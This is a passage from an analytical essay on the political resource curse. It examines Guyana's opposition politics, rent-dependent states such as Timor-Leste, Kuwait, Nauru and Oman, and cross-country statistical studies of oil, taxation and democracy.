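Parliament first met in November 2025 but did not choose Azruddin Mohamed as leader of the opposition until 26 January 2026, hours before the budget. The delay held up budget consultations, according to News Americas' *Azruddin Mohamed Now Officially Guyana's New Opposition Leader After Months Of Silence* (2026). Western governments and civil society groups had accused the authorities of putting off the session to keep Mohamed out of the post, The Independent's *Guyanese businessman facing US extradition elected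 opposition leader* reported. The government argued that his election could taint the legislature, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Businessman charged with fraud in U.S. elected Guyana opposition leader* (2026). Mohamed accused the government of persecuting him for entering politics.

On 30 October 2026 a magistrate jailed Mohamed to await trial on a cybercrime charge over the alleged sharing of police surveillance footage. According to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *L'opposition guyanaise demande l'autorisation pour qu'Azruddin Mohamed, son dirigeant emprisonné, puisse assister*, the footage showed a shooting that involved the head of police intelligence, who is also a witness in the extradition case. Dey's *Haddiyah Mohamed Sworn In As New WIN MP* reported that prison authorities had refused to let Mohamed attend parliament by video on 11 November. The director of prisons denied receiving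 any such request, according to Pravda.Ru's *WIN MPs seek virtual participation for detained leader Mohamed*. At a protest that day, a former minister called the government a "full-fledged dictatorship", according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Rally Demands Opposition Chief Freed* (2026).

That description goes too far for a country whose opposition had just won seats, elected its leader and protested outside parliament. The government's account is also incomplete. American prosecutors brought the smuggling case, so the Guyanese government did not invent it, but Guyanese police brought the cybercrime charge that put the opposition leader in prison. How the courts handle that charge will be better evidence of accountability than either side's claims.

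Guyana's democracy ratings have changed little. Freedom House has continued to class the country as Free since oil production began. V-Dem's recent annual reports list it among countries where democracy is declining, but still count it as an electoral democracy.

### What began before oil

Guyana's main political division is much older than its oil. Indo-Guyanese voters have traditionally supported the PPP/C, and Afro-Guyanese voters the People's National Congress (PNC), now the main party in the APNU alliance. The PNC governed from 1964 to 1992 and stayed in power through rigged elections from 1968. In the 1970s it nationalised sugar and bauxite, so that the state controlled most of the economy. Guyana therefore had an unaccountable government, and many citizens whose pay depended on it, before it produced any oil.

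These older habits could easily be mistaken for a resource curse. Each large party has reason to fear permanent exclusion if the other controls the state, which helps to explain both the 2020 dispute and the partisan use of public money. But neither of the two largest ethnic groups is a majority. At the 2012 census about 40% of the population was Indo-Guyanese and 30% Afro-Guyanese, so a party needs voters from outside its own group to win, and power changed hands in 1992, 2015 and 2020.

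WIN's success may have weakened this pattern, though it hurt the opposition much more than the government. The alliance around the PNC fell from 31 seats to 12, while the PPP/C gained three. WIN also gives some support to the income version of the claim, since its founder's family made its fortune in gold, outside both the oil industry and the government payroll. But the family was not fully independent of the government, as the authorities closed its businesses and bank accounts after the American sanctions.

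### What to watch over the next decade

The clearest evidence against the revenue version would be the PPP/C losing an election in 2030 or 2035, while oil income is well above taxes, and leaving office without a dispute like that of 2020. Court rulings against ministers and a parliament that meets regularly would also count against it. If these checks survive ten years in which taxes supply a quarter of the state's income, Guyana will look more like Botswana than a rentier autocracy.

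The claim would gain support if the checks weakened after tax reliance fell, starting with the institutions that handle oil money. Warning signs would include another increase in the withdrawal ceiling when savings begin to build up, late or missing notices of oil receipts, and an oversight committee that stops reporting. A third PPP/C victory would be weak evidence by itself, because a growing economy and a divided opposition could produce one without any oil curse.

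A long fall in the oil price would test tax bargaining theory in the other direction. The government would have to tax people it had freed from income tax, and the theory predicts that they would demand something in return, such as a withdrawal rule that needs opposition votes to change. If the government raised taxes without giving up any control, or covered the gap with more debt, Guyana would count against the theory. The income version depends instead on whether teachers, grant recipients and certified contractors can openly support the opposition without losing their money.

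## Governments that lived almost wholly on rents

Guyana expects oil to supply about 70% of its state income in 2026. Several governments have gone further and lived almost entirely on resource rent for years. At least one of them, Timor-Leste, has clearly stayed accountable, which weakens the revenue version of the claim. It has paid for most of its government with oil money since the late 2000s, and its voters have repeatedly removed the party in power. Three tiny Pacific states have also kept holding elections while living largely on phosphate or fishing fees. Kuwait had an elected assembly that could block its government's plans until the emir suspended it in 2024. Almost all the other states this dependent on rent have been autocracies.

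### Counting the extreme cases

This section covers every state where, from 2006 to 2010, oil, gas and minerals supplied more than about 80% of government revenue or rents from them came to about half of GDP. Oil prices were high in those years. Fixing this rule before looking at the results prevents anyone from picking only the successes. Eleven states meet it on IMF and World Bank estimates. The estimates are rough, and different accounting could move a state near either threshold in or out of the group.

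| State | Freedom House rating, 2010 | Who decided who governed |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | Not Free | One party, in power since 1975 |
| Bahrain | Not Free | The king |
| Brunei | Not Free | The sultan |
| Equatorial Guinea | Not Free | A president who took power in a 1979 coup |
| Iraq | Not Free | An elected parliament, with American troops in the country |
| Kuwait | Partly Free | The emir, with an elected assembly as a check |
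| Libya | Not Free | Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in a 1969 coup |
| Oman | Not Free | The sultan |
| Republic of Congo | Not Free | A president who returned to power through civil war in 1997 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | The king |
| Timor-Leste | Partly Free | Voters, who replaced the government in 2007 |

Only one of the eleven, Timor-Leste, was plainly a democracy. Iraq could count as a second, because Polity later gave it a score of 6, just enough to be classed as democratic, though Freedom House still rated it Not Free. Freedom House classed about 60% of the world's states as electoral democracies in 2010, and at that rate six or seven of the eleven would have been democracies.

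Lowering the threshold slightly would not help much. It would add Algeria, Azerbaijan, Chad, Gabon, Nigeria, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, but of these only Nigeria held seriously contested national elections for its leader, and its opposition first won power in 2015. South Sudan, which got nearly all its revenue from oil when it became independent in 2011, held no national election in its first fourteen years. Botswana in 2000 and Trinidad and Tobago in the mid-1970s would qualify only if the threshold dropped to about 60% of revenue.

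The count has two weaknesses as evidence for the revenue version. Six of the eleven are Arab states, and in 2010 the Arab states with little oil, such as Jordan, Tunisia and Egypt, were not democracies either. More importantly, none of the eleven was an established democracy when the rents arrived. The count therefore suggests that democracy rarely begins at this level of dependence, but it provides little evidence on whether an established democracy would survive there. The closest historical example is Venezuela, a democracy that relied mainly on oil revenue in the 1970s and lost its democratic government decades later.

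### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste, which occupies half of an island north of Australia, became independent in 2002 after 24 years of Indonesian occupation and a period of UN administration. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) reports that oil averaged 40% of its GDP from 2001, and that withdrawals from its sovereign wealth fund, the Petroleum Fund, averaged 85% of state spending between 2008 and 2022. Dependence was even heavier at its peak, when petroleum made up 76.9% of GDP in 2011 and 96% of state revenue in 2012, according to Neves in *Timor-Leste*. Domestic revenue covered only 10 to 13% of spending in the years he gives. In the simple model of a ruler's choice, that much tax is worth about 0.12 to the ruler, while escaping parliament is worth 0.405.

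Governments still lost elections and handed power to rival parties, in 2007, 2017, 2018 and 2023. Turnout has averaged just under 80%, although voting is not compulsory.

Schmoll and Swenson chose Timor-Leste because it was a "most-likely case", one where a theory predicts an outcome so strongly that the outcome's absence counts heavily against the theory. If the political resource curse occurs anywhere, it should have occurred there, since the country was poor, damaged by war and extremely dependent on oil. Its absence rules out the claim that this much dependence must end accountability, though one case cannot show that oil has no effect on average.

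They then test three explanations for the escape and reject all of them. The first is that good institutions came before the oil, as in Norway. Portugal, the colonial power until 1975, left a population that was 80% illiterate. Indonesians held most senior posts during the occupation, and they left in 1999 while militias destroyed about 70% of the infrastructure. V-Dem's electoral democracy score for 1999 was 0.09.

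The second explanation is good management of the oil money. The 2005 law that created the fund set the sustainable level of withdrawals at 3% of the country's petroleum wealth, and a 2007 review ranked the fund third out of 32 for its governance. But the government withdrew nothing for the first two years, when the country had its worst political violence since independence. Governments have exceeded the sustainable level in every year since 2009 except 2013, and the country's democracy scores rose over the same period.

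The third explanation, that conditions favoured democracy, is no stronger than the first two. In 2014, 42% of the population lived below the poverty line. In 2006 a dispute between soldiers from the east and west of the country turned into riots that killed 36 people and drove 150,000 from their homes.

Schmoll and Swenson credit four other things instead:

- The main parties were committed to democracy.
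- Those parties had wide public support from the independence struggle.
- No single party could dominate the others.
- Foreign governments and the UN supported elections without picking a winner.

The expert ratings cited as evidence of democratic commitment in Timor-Leste are partly circular. Fretilin, the largest party at independence, scored 3.23 out of 4 for its commitment to pluralism, between the American Republicans (2.92) and Democrats (3.27). But experts judge parties partly by their conduct, so a party that accepts defeat will tend to get a high score. The events of 2015 to 2017 are better evidence. Fretilin and its main rival, the CNRT, governed together in those years and could have kept sharing the oil money indefinitely. Instead, they competed against each other in 2017, at the risk of losing access to it.

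The lack of a dominant party in Timor-Leste probably mattered a lot. Fretilin won the most seats in 2001 but too few to write the constitution alone. As a result, parliament is elected by proportional representation, which makes it hard for one party to govern by itself. Mehlum and colleagues made a similar argument about Norway.

Schmoll and Swenson may also dismiss the fund's rules too quickly. The limit on withdrawals failed, but the law also requires governments to ask parliament before withdrawing more than the sustainable amount, and they have done so. So no party could use the fund without a parliamentary majority, and majorities kept changing. Norway's Storting controlled its country's windfall in the same way, as did Chile's Congress after the civil war of 1891.

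Timorese voters have removed governments, but this has not given them good control over how the money is spent. Payments to veterans of the independence struggle have exceeded all health spending since at least 2010, and one senior official admitted that about 60% of infrastructure projects were of poor quality. But spending on the police and the army has stayed at about 5 to 6% of the total, so oil has not paid for a large apparatus of repression.

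The income version of the claim fits this case better than the revenue version. Neves reports that the government paid 54.4% of all household wage income, but this figure overstates dependence on the state because public employees were only about 3.5% of the population and many rural people lived by farming. A family that grows its own food can vote against a minister without losing its livelihood. The labor version fits less well, since the main gas plant was in Darwin, Australia, and the industry needed few Timorese workers.

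Citizens have also restrained their politicians between elections. In September 2025 students in Dili, the capital, protested for several days against a plan to buy new cars for members of parliament. Parliament dropped the plan and then voted to end lifetime pensions for its former members. The students were defending money that came almost entirely from oil, much as Chilean students did during the copper boom.

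Bayu-Undan, the field that supplied most of Timor-Leste's oil and gas income, stopped producing in 2025. The government's proposed 2027 budget is about $2.57 billion, more than 60% of non-oil GDP, and its petroleum fund holds $18.43 billion, according to RTP's *Timor-Leste continua a gastar "muito mais" do que as suas receitas* (2026). The government plans to withdraw roughly 7.5% of the fund, about two and a half times the sustainable amount, while Norway withdraws 2.8% of its fund.

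If the fund earned 3% a year after inflation and the government withdrew the same amount every year, it would last about 17 years. RTP says it may run out in 2039, which implies rising withdrawals or lower returns. RTP's *FMI destaca apoio a reformas em Timor-Leste* reported that an IMF mission in August 2026 also warned that the fund could be empty by the late 2030s.

Timor-Leste's government plans to introduce VAT, according to RTP's *Governo timorense prevê crescimento económico de 4,3% em 2026*. This would reverse the usual order of tax bargaining, because Timorese citizens won a say in government before the state taxed them much. If taxes add to accountability, parliament and the public should examine spending more closely as VAT takes effect. They already argue about spending; in November 2026, for example, the campaign group La'o Hamutuk criticised public spending and the management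 of the fund and called for a budget that creates jobs, according to Executive Digest's *ONG timorense pede Orçamento do Estado focado na diversificação económica* (2026).

Prime Minister Xanana Gusmão would rather find more rent. That month he called petroleum development the basis of real independence for the Timorese people, RTP's *Desenvolvimento petrolífero é verdadeira independência para povo timorense* (2026) reported. His main hope is Greater Sunrise, a large gas field disputed for decades.

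Gusmão led the resistance to Indonesia and is now 80. The president, José Ramos-Horta, was the resistance's best-known diplomat. Schmoll and Swenson argue that the founders' beliefs and prestige protected Timorese democracy. If they are right, this protection has so far been tested with only one generation of leaders.

### Nauru, Kiribati and Tuvalu

The eleven-state count leaves out some very small states. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, depended almost entirely on phosphate from independence in 1968 until the deposits ran down around 1990. It had no income tax until 2014. Nauruans still voted throughout, and their parliament could remove presidents. Hammer DeRoburt, who led the country to independence, lost the presidency in 1976, regained it in 1978 and lost it again in a no-confidence vote in 1989.

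Nauru's politicians were much less accountable for the money. The trust funds meant to support the island after the phosphate ran out held more than A$1 billion at their peak, and most of that was lost to bad investments, borrowing and overspending. Voters could change the government, but they had little reliable information about the accounts. Losing the savings was a smaller failure than losing the vote would have been, but it has hurt Nauruans ever since.

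From 2012 Australia paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers, which gave it a new source of rent. In 2014 the government deported its magistrate, cancelled the visa of its chief justice and used its majority to suspend opposition members from parliament. In 2018 it ended the right of appeal to Australia's High Court. These events fit the fear that rents weaken the checks on a government between elections while leaving the elections in place. Elections could still remove a president, and in 2019 Baron Waqa lost his seat in parliament and therefore his office.

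The governments of Kiribati and Tuvalu depend largely on tuna fishing fees. Together with Nauru and five other Pacific states, they limit the number of days that large foreign vessels may fish in their waters and sell those days to the fleets. This arrangement increased their fishing income several times over in the early 2010s. By the late 2010s, fishing fees supplied around 70% of Kiribati's revenue excluding foreign aid and roughly half of Tuvalu's. Tuvalu also earns money from its internet domain, .tv. The fishing fees are resource rent because foreign crews catch the fish and the state bears little of the cost.

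Both countries have remained democracies. Kiribati's opposition won the presidency in 2016, and Tuvalu's prime minister, Kausea Natano, lost his seat in the election of January 2024. But in 2022 Kiribati's government tried to deport a High Court judge, David Lambourne, who is married to the leader of the opposition, and then suspended the Court of Appeal judges who had ruled in his favour.

Including the three islands would add precedents, but their size makes them poor models for larger states. Tuvalu has 16 members of parliament for about 11,000 people and Nauru has 19 for about 12,000, so voters often know their minister personally and may be related to him. None of the three has an army, so a ruler who refused to leave would have only a small police force to protect him. They also depend on aid from Australia and New Zealand, whose governments can object to abuses.

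Small size alone is not enough. Brunei has about 450,000 people, has held no national election since 1962 and pays Gurkha soldiers from Nepal to help guard its sultan. Unlike the islands, it had a monarch under British protection before its oil money grew large.

### Kuwait's assembly

Kuwait came closer than any other Gulf monarchy to holding its ruler to account while the government lived on oil money. Al Khouri (2008), in *Kuwait*, calculates that oil supplied 88.7% of government revenue in 2003/4 and 93.2% in 2007/8. Over the same years Kuwaitis voted in contested elections, where turnout was 70% in May 2008, and their representatives questioned ministers about corruption.

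Kuwait's 1962 constitution created an assembly with 50 elected members. The emir appointed the prime minister and the cabinet, so voters could not replace the government directly. But the assembly could reject laws, question ministers and remove them individually by a vote of no confidence. It could also declare that it would not work with the prime minister, which forced the emir either to dismiss him or to call an election.

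Members used these powers. In 1999 they rejected a decree that gave women the vote, and in 2005 they approved the change. In 2006 they voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. Their opposition helped to sink a $17 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical in 2008, and the cancellation cost Kuwait more than $2 billion in damages. For years members also refused to renew the government's authority to borrow. Some of these decisions were unwise, but Kuwait's rulers had to accept them despite having almost no need of taxpayers.

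The origins of Kuwait's assembly partly support tax bargaining theory. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on pearl merchants. When one ruler raised taxes in 1910, leading merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and divers, and he gave way to get them back. Bates and Lien's model predicts such concessions to people with mobile assets. The merchants formed an elected council in 1938, but the ruler dissolved it within months after it tried to take control of the first oil payments. Oil later made the ruling family rich enough to do without the merchants' taxes.

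The political scientist Michael Herb explains the later assembly by the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait as soon as it became independent in 1961. The emir needed to show that Kuwaitis supported their own state, and a constitution helped. The same need returned when Iraq invaded in 1990. The exiled government could pay its bills and support many refugees from oil money it had invested abroad, without taxes or control of its territory. But it still needed citizens to declare their loyalty, and at a meeting in Saudi Arabia that October the crown prince promised to restore the constitution. Elections followed in 1992. So citizens can have bargaining power for reasons unrelated to money, at least while a ruler fears for the country's survival.

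Arwa (2008) argues in a master's thesis, *Oil vs. Democracy*, that oil money strengthened Kuwaiti groups that could oppose the ruler. The government spread its wealth through schools, contracts and business favours, and the recipients used it to build their own organisations. The chamber of commerce elects its own board and is funded by subscriptions and fees. In the 1970s the government promoted Islamists to offset the merchants, but the Islamists also became an opposition. Arwa finds that the equivalent groups in Morocco, which has little oil, remained much more dependent on the king. Two countries cannot prove the point, but the comparison counts against the view that rent always prevents independent groups from forming.

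Kuwait is a harder test of the labor version. Only about a third of its 4 to 5 million residents are citizens. Foreigners hold roughly 95% of private-sector jobs, while more than four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state. Foreign workers cannot vote or lead a union, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer. When Bangladeshi cleaners went on strike over pay in 2008, the government raised wages but deported hundreds of them. The private economy therefore depends mostly on people with almost no political power and needs little labor from the citizens, who have political rights.

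Kuwait's rulers have still needed some of their citizens' labor. Citizens run the ministries and hold most jobs in the state oil company. When thousands of these oil workers went on strike in April 2016, oil output fell by more than half on the first day, though the strike ended after three days without a clear concession. But for decades stateless residents filled much of the lower ranks of the army, so the ruling family did not always depend on citizens for its soldiers.

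Dependence on public pay did not stop Kuwaiti voters from making demands either. They elected members who called for higher salaries, more benefits and the cancellation of private debts, and who opposed the new taxes and subsidy cuts that governments proposed. This contradicts the strong form of the income version. It also shows why voters in oil states can be hard to govern, since Kuwaitis had good reason to claim more of the rent and little reason to worry about paying for it.

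Kuwait's assembly lost its powers in 2024. The emir, Sheikh Meshal, dissolved it in February, but an election in April returned much the same parliament, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024). On 10 May he dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) reported that he and the government took over its legislative powers, with no clear procedure for restoring the assembly.

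The emir's complaints are good evidence that the assembly had mattered. He accused members of obstructing the appointment of ministers, according to Radio Pakistan's *Kuwaiti Emir dissolves National Assembly*. He also said some governments had committed serious violations under parliamentary pressure, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait's National Assembly dissolved, constitution articles suspended for four years*.

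Kuwait's emirs had suspended the assembly twice before, in 1976 and 1986, and it returned both times. The recent changes go further because they reduce the number of people who could vote for a new assembly. Since 2024 the authorities have stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, including women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage since 1987, according to Watson's *Kuwait entzieht Eingebürgerten das Wahlrecht*. Deutschlandfunk's *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the emir signed a decree taking the vote from naturalised citizens, who had previously gained it after 30 years. In September the country's highest court sentenced many former assembly members to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

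The simple model suggests that the emir could do this because abolishing the assembly cost him almost no revenue. Only other losses, such as strikes, mutinies or foreign disapproval, could have stopped him, and few of these followed. The Iraqi threat that had made citizens' loyalty valuable had also faded. The government has since introduced a 15% tax on large multinational companies and restored its power to borrow, both by decree. Kuwait kept an assembly with real power for most of six decades while living on oil, but when the emir decided to close it, citizens had little they could withhold to stop him.

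### Welfare without accountability

Most of the eleven states never reached even Kuwait's level of accountability, but their citizens' lives differ widely. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Oman's child mortality fell to 9 per thousand by 2010. Equatorial Guinea's fell from 263 per thousand in 1971 but was still 109, worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. A small circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the oil money.

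Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to neglect their people by default, since the rulers do not need a healthy, educated workforce for revenue and may fear educated opponents. Rulers become generous when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Oman faced such a movement in the Dhofar rebellion, a left-wing insurgency that lasted until the mid-1970s. A separatist movement should not have this effect, because better clinics are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state, and rulers usually treat separatism as a military problem.

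Oil revenue lets a ruler who faces a revolt pay both soldiers and teachers, when other rulers would have to choose between them. Eibl and Hertog tested this by comparing oil states that faced such threats with oil states that did not. In the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and inequality in health and education fell. The results for primary schools were mixed, and the effect appeared only in oil states.

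Fear of citizens can therefore make a ruler spend money on them without giving them any means to question or replace him. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers prefer welfare to political reform because they give up some of the rent but none of their control. The Intelligence Curse objects that a regime that has bought off its people could later return to repression. Eibl and Hertog think welfare is more durable, because cutting it gives opponents something to organise around. Oman's record so far supports their view. The government promised 50,000 jobs after protests in 2011, and it has kept its schools and clinics through long periods of low oil prices.

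Oman is also becoming a test of whether taxation gives citizens more power. The government introduced VAT in 2021 and has decreed a 5% income tax on high earners from 2028, the first personal income tax in the Gulf monarchies. Omanis elect a consultative council, but it cannot choose or dismiss the government. If they gain more power after 2028, it will be a rare success for the revenue version in a country this dependent on rents. But a tax on only the richest 1% or so may not be enough to start a bargain.

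Neither ruler relied entirely on his own people for protection. British officers commanded much of the Omani army during the Dhofar war, many of its soldiers came from Baluchistan, and Iran sent troops. Obiang used a Moroccan guard for years after his coup. Foreign guards made both men less dependent on citizens' labor, yet Omanis got clinics and Equatorial Guineans did not. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the sultan's fear of an organised rebellion. In their account, citizens got better services in return for their acquiescence, but no right to remove him.

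## What cross-country statistics show

Since 2001, political scientists and economists have compared many countries over several decades to try to estimate what usually happens when governments live on resource rents, which histories of individual countries can't show. Most find that countries with more oil are less democratic, though they disagree about whether oil is the cause. Their evidence that taxes protect a country from the resource curse is much weaker.

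### The dispute over oil

Ross's 2001 study covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He converted Polity democracy scores to a scale from 0 to 10 and related each country's score to its oil and mineral exports five years earlier, as shares of GDP. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and its OECD membership. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and minerals had a similar effect.

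This design relies heavily on differences between countries. Kuwait had a ruling family long before it had oil, so anyone who compares it with Denmark may blame oil for effects of the family's earlier power. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which remove all differences between countries that stay constant over time and leave only changes within each country.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, criticised earlier regressions for neglecting such lasting differences and for covering too few years. They collected records of resource income, some going back to 1800, and followed each country as its reliance on resources rose and fell. They found that growing reliance did not make countries less democratic over the long run. The longer record matters for Venezuela, which was already a dictatorship when its oil industry took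 off in the 1920s and became a democracy in 1958 while depending on oil.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data with the same models, and also allowed three or five years for oil to take effect. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980, which they attribute to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo had assumed that the relationship between oil and democracy stayed the same for 200 years, so decades when governments received little of the oil money could hide its effect in later decades.

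Andersen and Ross divide every country's history at the same date, but governments took control of their oil at different times. Mexico did so in 1938. A sharper test would compare each country's politics before and after its own government took over the rents. That would help separate the effect of oil money from other changes around 1980.

Smith and Waldner offered another explanation in 2021, that a set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa has been mistaken for a worldwide curse. If they are right, a regression that includes the region wrongly attributes the effects of those events to oil, and the estimated effect of oil should mostly disappear when the region is excluded.

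### Measuring the government's money

Prichard and colleagues tested the make-up of state revenue, which the theory is about, rather than the value of the resources extracted. Among the 18 resource-dependent countries for which Haber and Menaldo had both figures, the correlation between resource income and resources' share of state revenue was only 0.65, so one measure accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other (0.65 squared).

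The data run from 1990 to 2010, and the main regressions use about 2,600 yearly observations from about 155 countries. "Non-tax revenue" here includes taxes on oil companies, along with fees and other small items, but every country that collected more than 10% of GDP in non-tax revenue was a major resource producer.

In 29 countries, ordinary taxes supplied less than 60% of revenue. Of these, only Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste counted as democracies, even by a lenient standard. Botswana's democracy is therefore surprising on this measure, but Norway's and Chile's are not, because neither country was among the 29.

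An average cannot show which came first, so Prichard and colleagues also used several statistical methods with different weaknesses. One is the system generalised method of moments (system GMM), which uses earlier values of the variables to reduce the risk of mistaking democracy's effect on revenue for revenue's effect on democracy. They rescaled Polity to run from 0 to 100. With all their control variables, the estimate is roughly

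democracy this year = 0.867 × democracy last year + 15.9 × tax reliance last year + other terms.

A rise of 10 percentage points in tax reliance, which is measured from 0 to 1, adds 1.6 points to the democracy score in the first year. Because most of each year's score carries over into the next, the effect accumulates to 1.59 ÷ (1 − 0.867), or about 12 points. About half of that increase comes within five years.

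Prichard and colleagues calculate that a country moving from Senegal's tax reliance (91%) to Nigeria's (22%) would eventually lose 80 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the gap between the United States and Kazakhstan. But this long-run figure depends heavily on the 0.867 estimate. If the true value were 0.90, which is within the normal margin of error, the loss would be about 110 points, more than the scale allows.

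They also estimated the relationship separately in each country and averaged the results, which allows oil to matter more in some countries than in others but does not rule out reverse causation. In addition, they applied Haber and Menaldo's equation to their own data. The table gives the long-run change in the democracy score, calculated from the fullest version of each method. Stars mark estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

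| Method | Tax reliance up 10 percentage points | Non-tax revenue up by 10% of GDP | Taxes up by 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| System GMM | +11.9 | −21.6 | −18.6* |
| Separate estimates for each country, averaged | +2.1 | −15.5 | +5.2* |
| Haber and Menaldo's equation | +1.0* | −3.6 | −3.4* |

More non-tax revenue is associated with less democracy under every method, though the size of the effect varies sixfold. This is the best statistical evidence for a political curse, and it mostly held when Prichard and colleagues left out particular groups of countries. Leaving out the Middle East and North Africa weakened the results only slightly, which counts against Smith and Waldner's regional explanation.

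Other checks gave weaker support. A plain fixed-effects regression, which uses only changes within countries, estimated the effect of tax reliance at close to zero. Prichard and colleagues reply that this method is biased downwards and that the curse is a long-run difference between kinds of state, not a quick response to changes in revenue. The long-run view is a fair reading of the theory, but the stronger results then depend partly on differences between countries, where high taxes and old institutions are hardest to separate.

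Prichard and colleagues (2018) also find that oil drives the curse more than minerals do, which they attribute to governments' greater success in turning oil wealth into revenue. That explanation fits Chile, where private companies mine much of the copper, but not Botswana, whose government captured nearly all of the diamond rent and should have been as exposed to the curse as an oil state.

### The weaker evidence on taxes

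A country's tax reliance can rise because it collects more tax or because it receives less rent. If a state collects 15 from taxes and 15 from oil, its tax reliance is 50%, and this rises to 67% if it doubles its tax revenue or if its oil revenue halves. In the simple model of a ruler's choice, both changes strengthen taxpayers equally because only the ratio of tax to rent matters. The statistics consistently support only the effect of less rent. The estimated effect of higher taxes is negative under two methods and positive under a third, and none of the three estimates is reliable.

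These results matter for the claim that taxes, and not just limited rents, helped Norway, Botswana and Chile. A country whose oil revenue is 5% of GDP may be safer than one where it is 40%, even if neither taxes its citizens. Norway and Chile could have escaped the resource curse more because their economies were large relative to their rents than because of their taxes.

Prichard and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they describe as speculative, why taxes might matter without showing up clearly in the regressions. A ruler might grant elections first in order to raise taxes later, or concede them after a tax revolt has already reduced his revenue. Neither case fits the regressions, which assume that taxes rise before democracy increases. High taxes can also be a sign of an effective state, whether or not it is democratic. Pinochet, for example, raised taxes without any bargain by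 introducing a VAT while Chile had no parliament.

In 2004 Ross tested the link between taxes and democracy directly, again in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Taxes as a share of GDP had no clear effect, but taxes relative to government spending did. Ross took this to mean that citizens object when they pay more for the same services. But taxes also rise relative to spending when oil revenue falls, so this ratio is ambiguous in the same way as tax reliance. Later researchers have cited the study both as evidence that taxes matter and as evidence that they do not.

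Khan (2014), in *From Revenues to Democracy?*, found a clearer benefit to democracy from taxes in 132 countries between 1990 and 2009. The study adds resource rent to Bates and Lien's model of tax bargaining, and predicts that an extra unit of tax should help democracy as much as an extra unit of rent harms it. In a simple comparison across countries, an extra 1% of GDP in taxes went with a democracy score 1.1 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an extra 1% of GDP in rents with a score 0.9 points lower, which is close to the prediction. But richer countries with older parliaments usually collect more tax, so this comparison can't show whether taxes, wealth or older parliaments made them democratic. According to the study's summary, Khan's more demanding tests also support the model.

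Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, found further support in 47 African countries from 1980 to 2015, using V-Dem's measure of how far citizens can hold rulers to account. Accountability was higher where governments collected more tax, mainly because of direct taxes such as income tax. Tax bargaining theory would predict this larger role for direct taxes if people resist taxes more when they notice them.

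To check that accountability was not causing the higher taxes, Dom predicted tax revenue from shocks to export prices and exchange rates. This check works only if the shocks affect accountability through taxes alone, which is doubtful, because a fall in export prices can also put people out of work and turn them against the government. Dom also reports that Thushyanthan Baskaran's 2014 study found a positive effect of taxes on democracy, but that the effect disappeared when Baskaran left out African countries. During the 1990s, many African governments introduced VAT and held their first contested elections in years, often under pressure from foreign lenders and donors, so some of the link between taxes and accountability may reflect that shared pressure.

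### Countries that were already democratic

Norway, Botswana and Chile all had elections before their largest resource revenues arrived, although Chile later lost and regained its democracy. Statistics on established democracies are therefore more relevant to the claim than an average over all countries.

Prichard and colleagues estimated how likely countries were to change from one type of government to the other in a given year. The figures below are for a country with the average income and growth of developing countries and no civil war. The last column is calculated by holding the yearly chance constant for 20 years.

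| Starting point | Change | Chance per year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, non-tax revenue 2% of GDP | To democracy | 4.2% | 58% |
| Autocracy, non-tax revenue 10% of GDP | To democracy | 1.6% | 27% |
| Autocracy, non-tax revenue 20% of GDP | To democracy | 0.4% | 8% |
| Democracy, tax reliance 90% | To autocracy | 0.7% | 13% |
| Democracy, tax reliance 60% | To autocracy | 1.9% | 32% |
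| Democracy, tax reliance 20% | To autocracy | 7.4% | 78% |

Among democracies, non-tax revenue alone made much less difference. In a democracy that collected an average amount of tax, a rise in non-tax revenue from 2% to 20% of GDP increased the yearly chance of becoming an autocracy from 1.0% to only 2.1%. Prichard and colleagues infer that democracies are most at risk when they combine large rents with weak tax collection. Of their results, this comes closest to supporting the claim that taxes protected Norway and Chile.

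The evidence for this pattern is thin, however. The data contain only 16 changes from democracy to autocracy, and for a democracy with 20% tax reliance, the uncertainty range for the yearly risk of such a change runs from zero to 19%. The pattern may also reflect the strength of the state, because in the same estimates, higher taxes as a share of GDP seem to make democracies more likely to survive and autocracies less likely to become democratic. A competent tax office may help any government stay in power. Morrison made a similar argument about non-tax revenue, but it fits taxes better in these data.

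Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden increases in resource income had no effect on the political systems of democracies but made autocracies more autocratic. The effect was almost zero in the most entrenched autocracies, perhaps because their rulers had little opposition left to suppress.

This agrees with Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil shocks damaged democracy in most of the 12 countries they studied, but not where it had been strong beforehand. They measured the damage by comparing each country after the shock with a weighted mix of other countries that had matched it until then.

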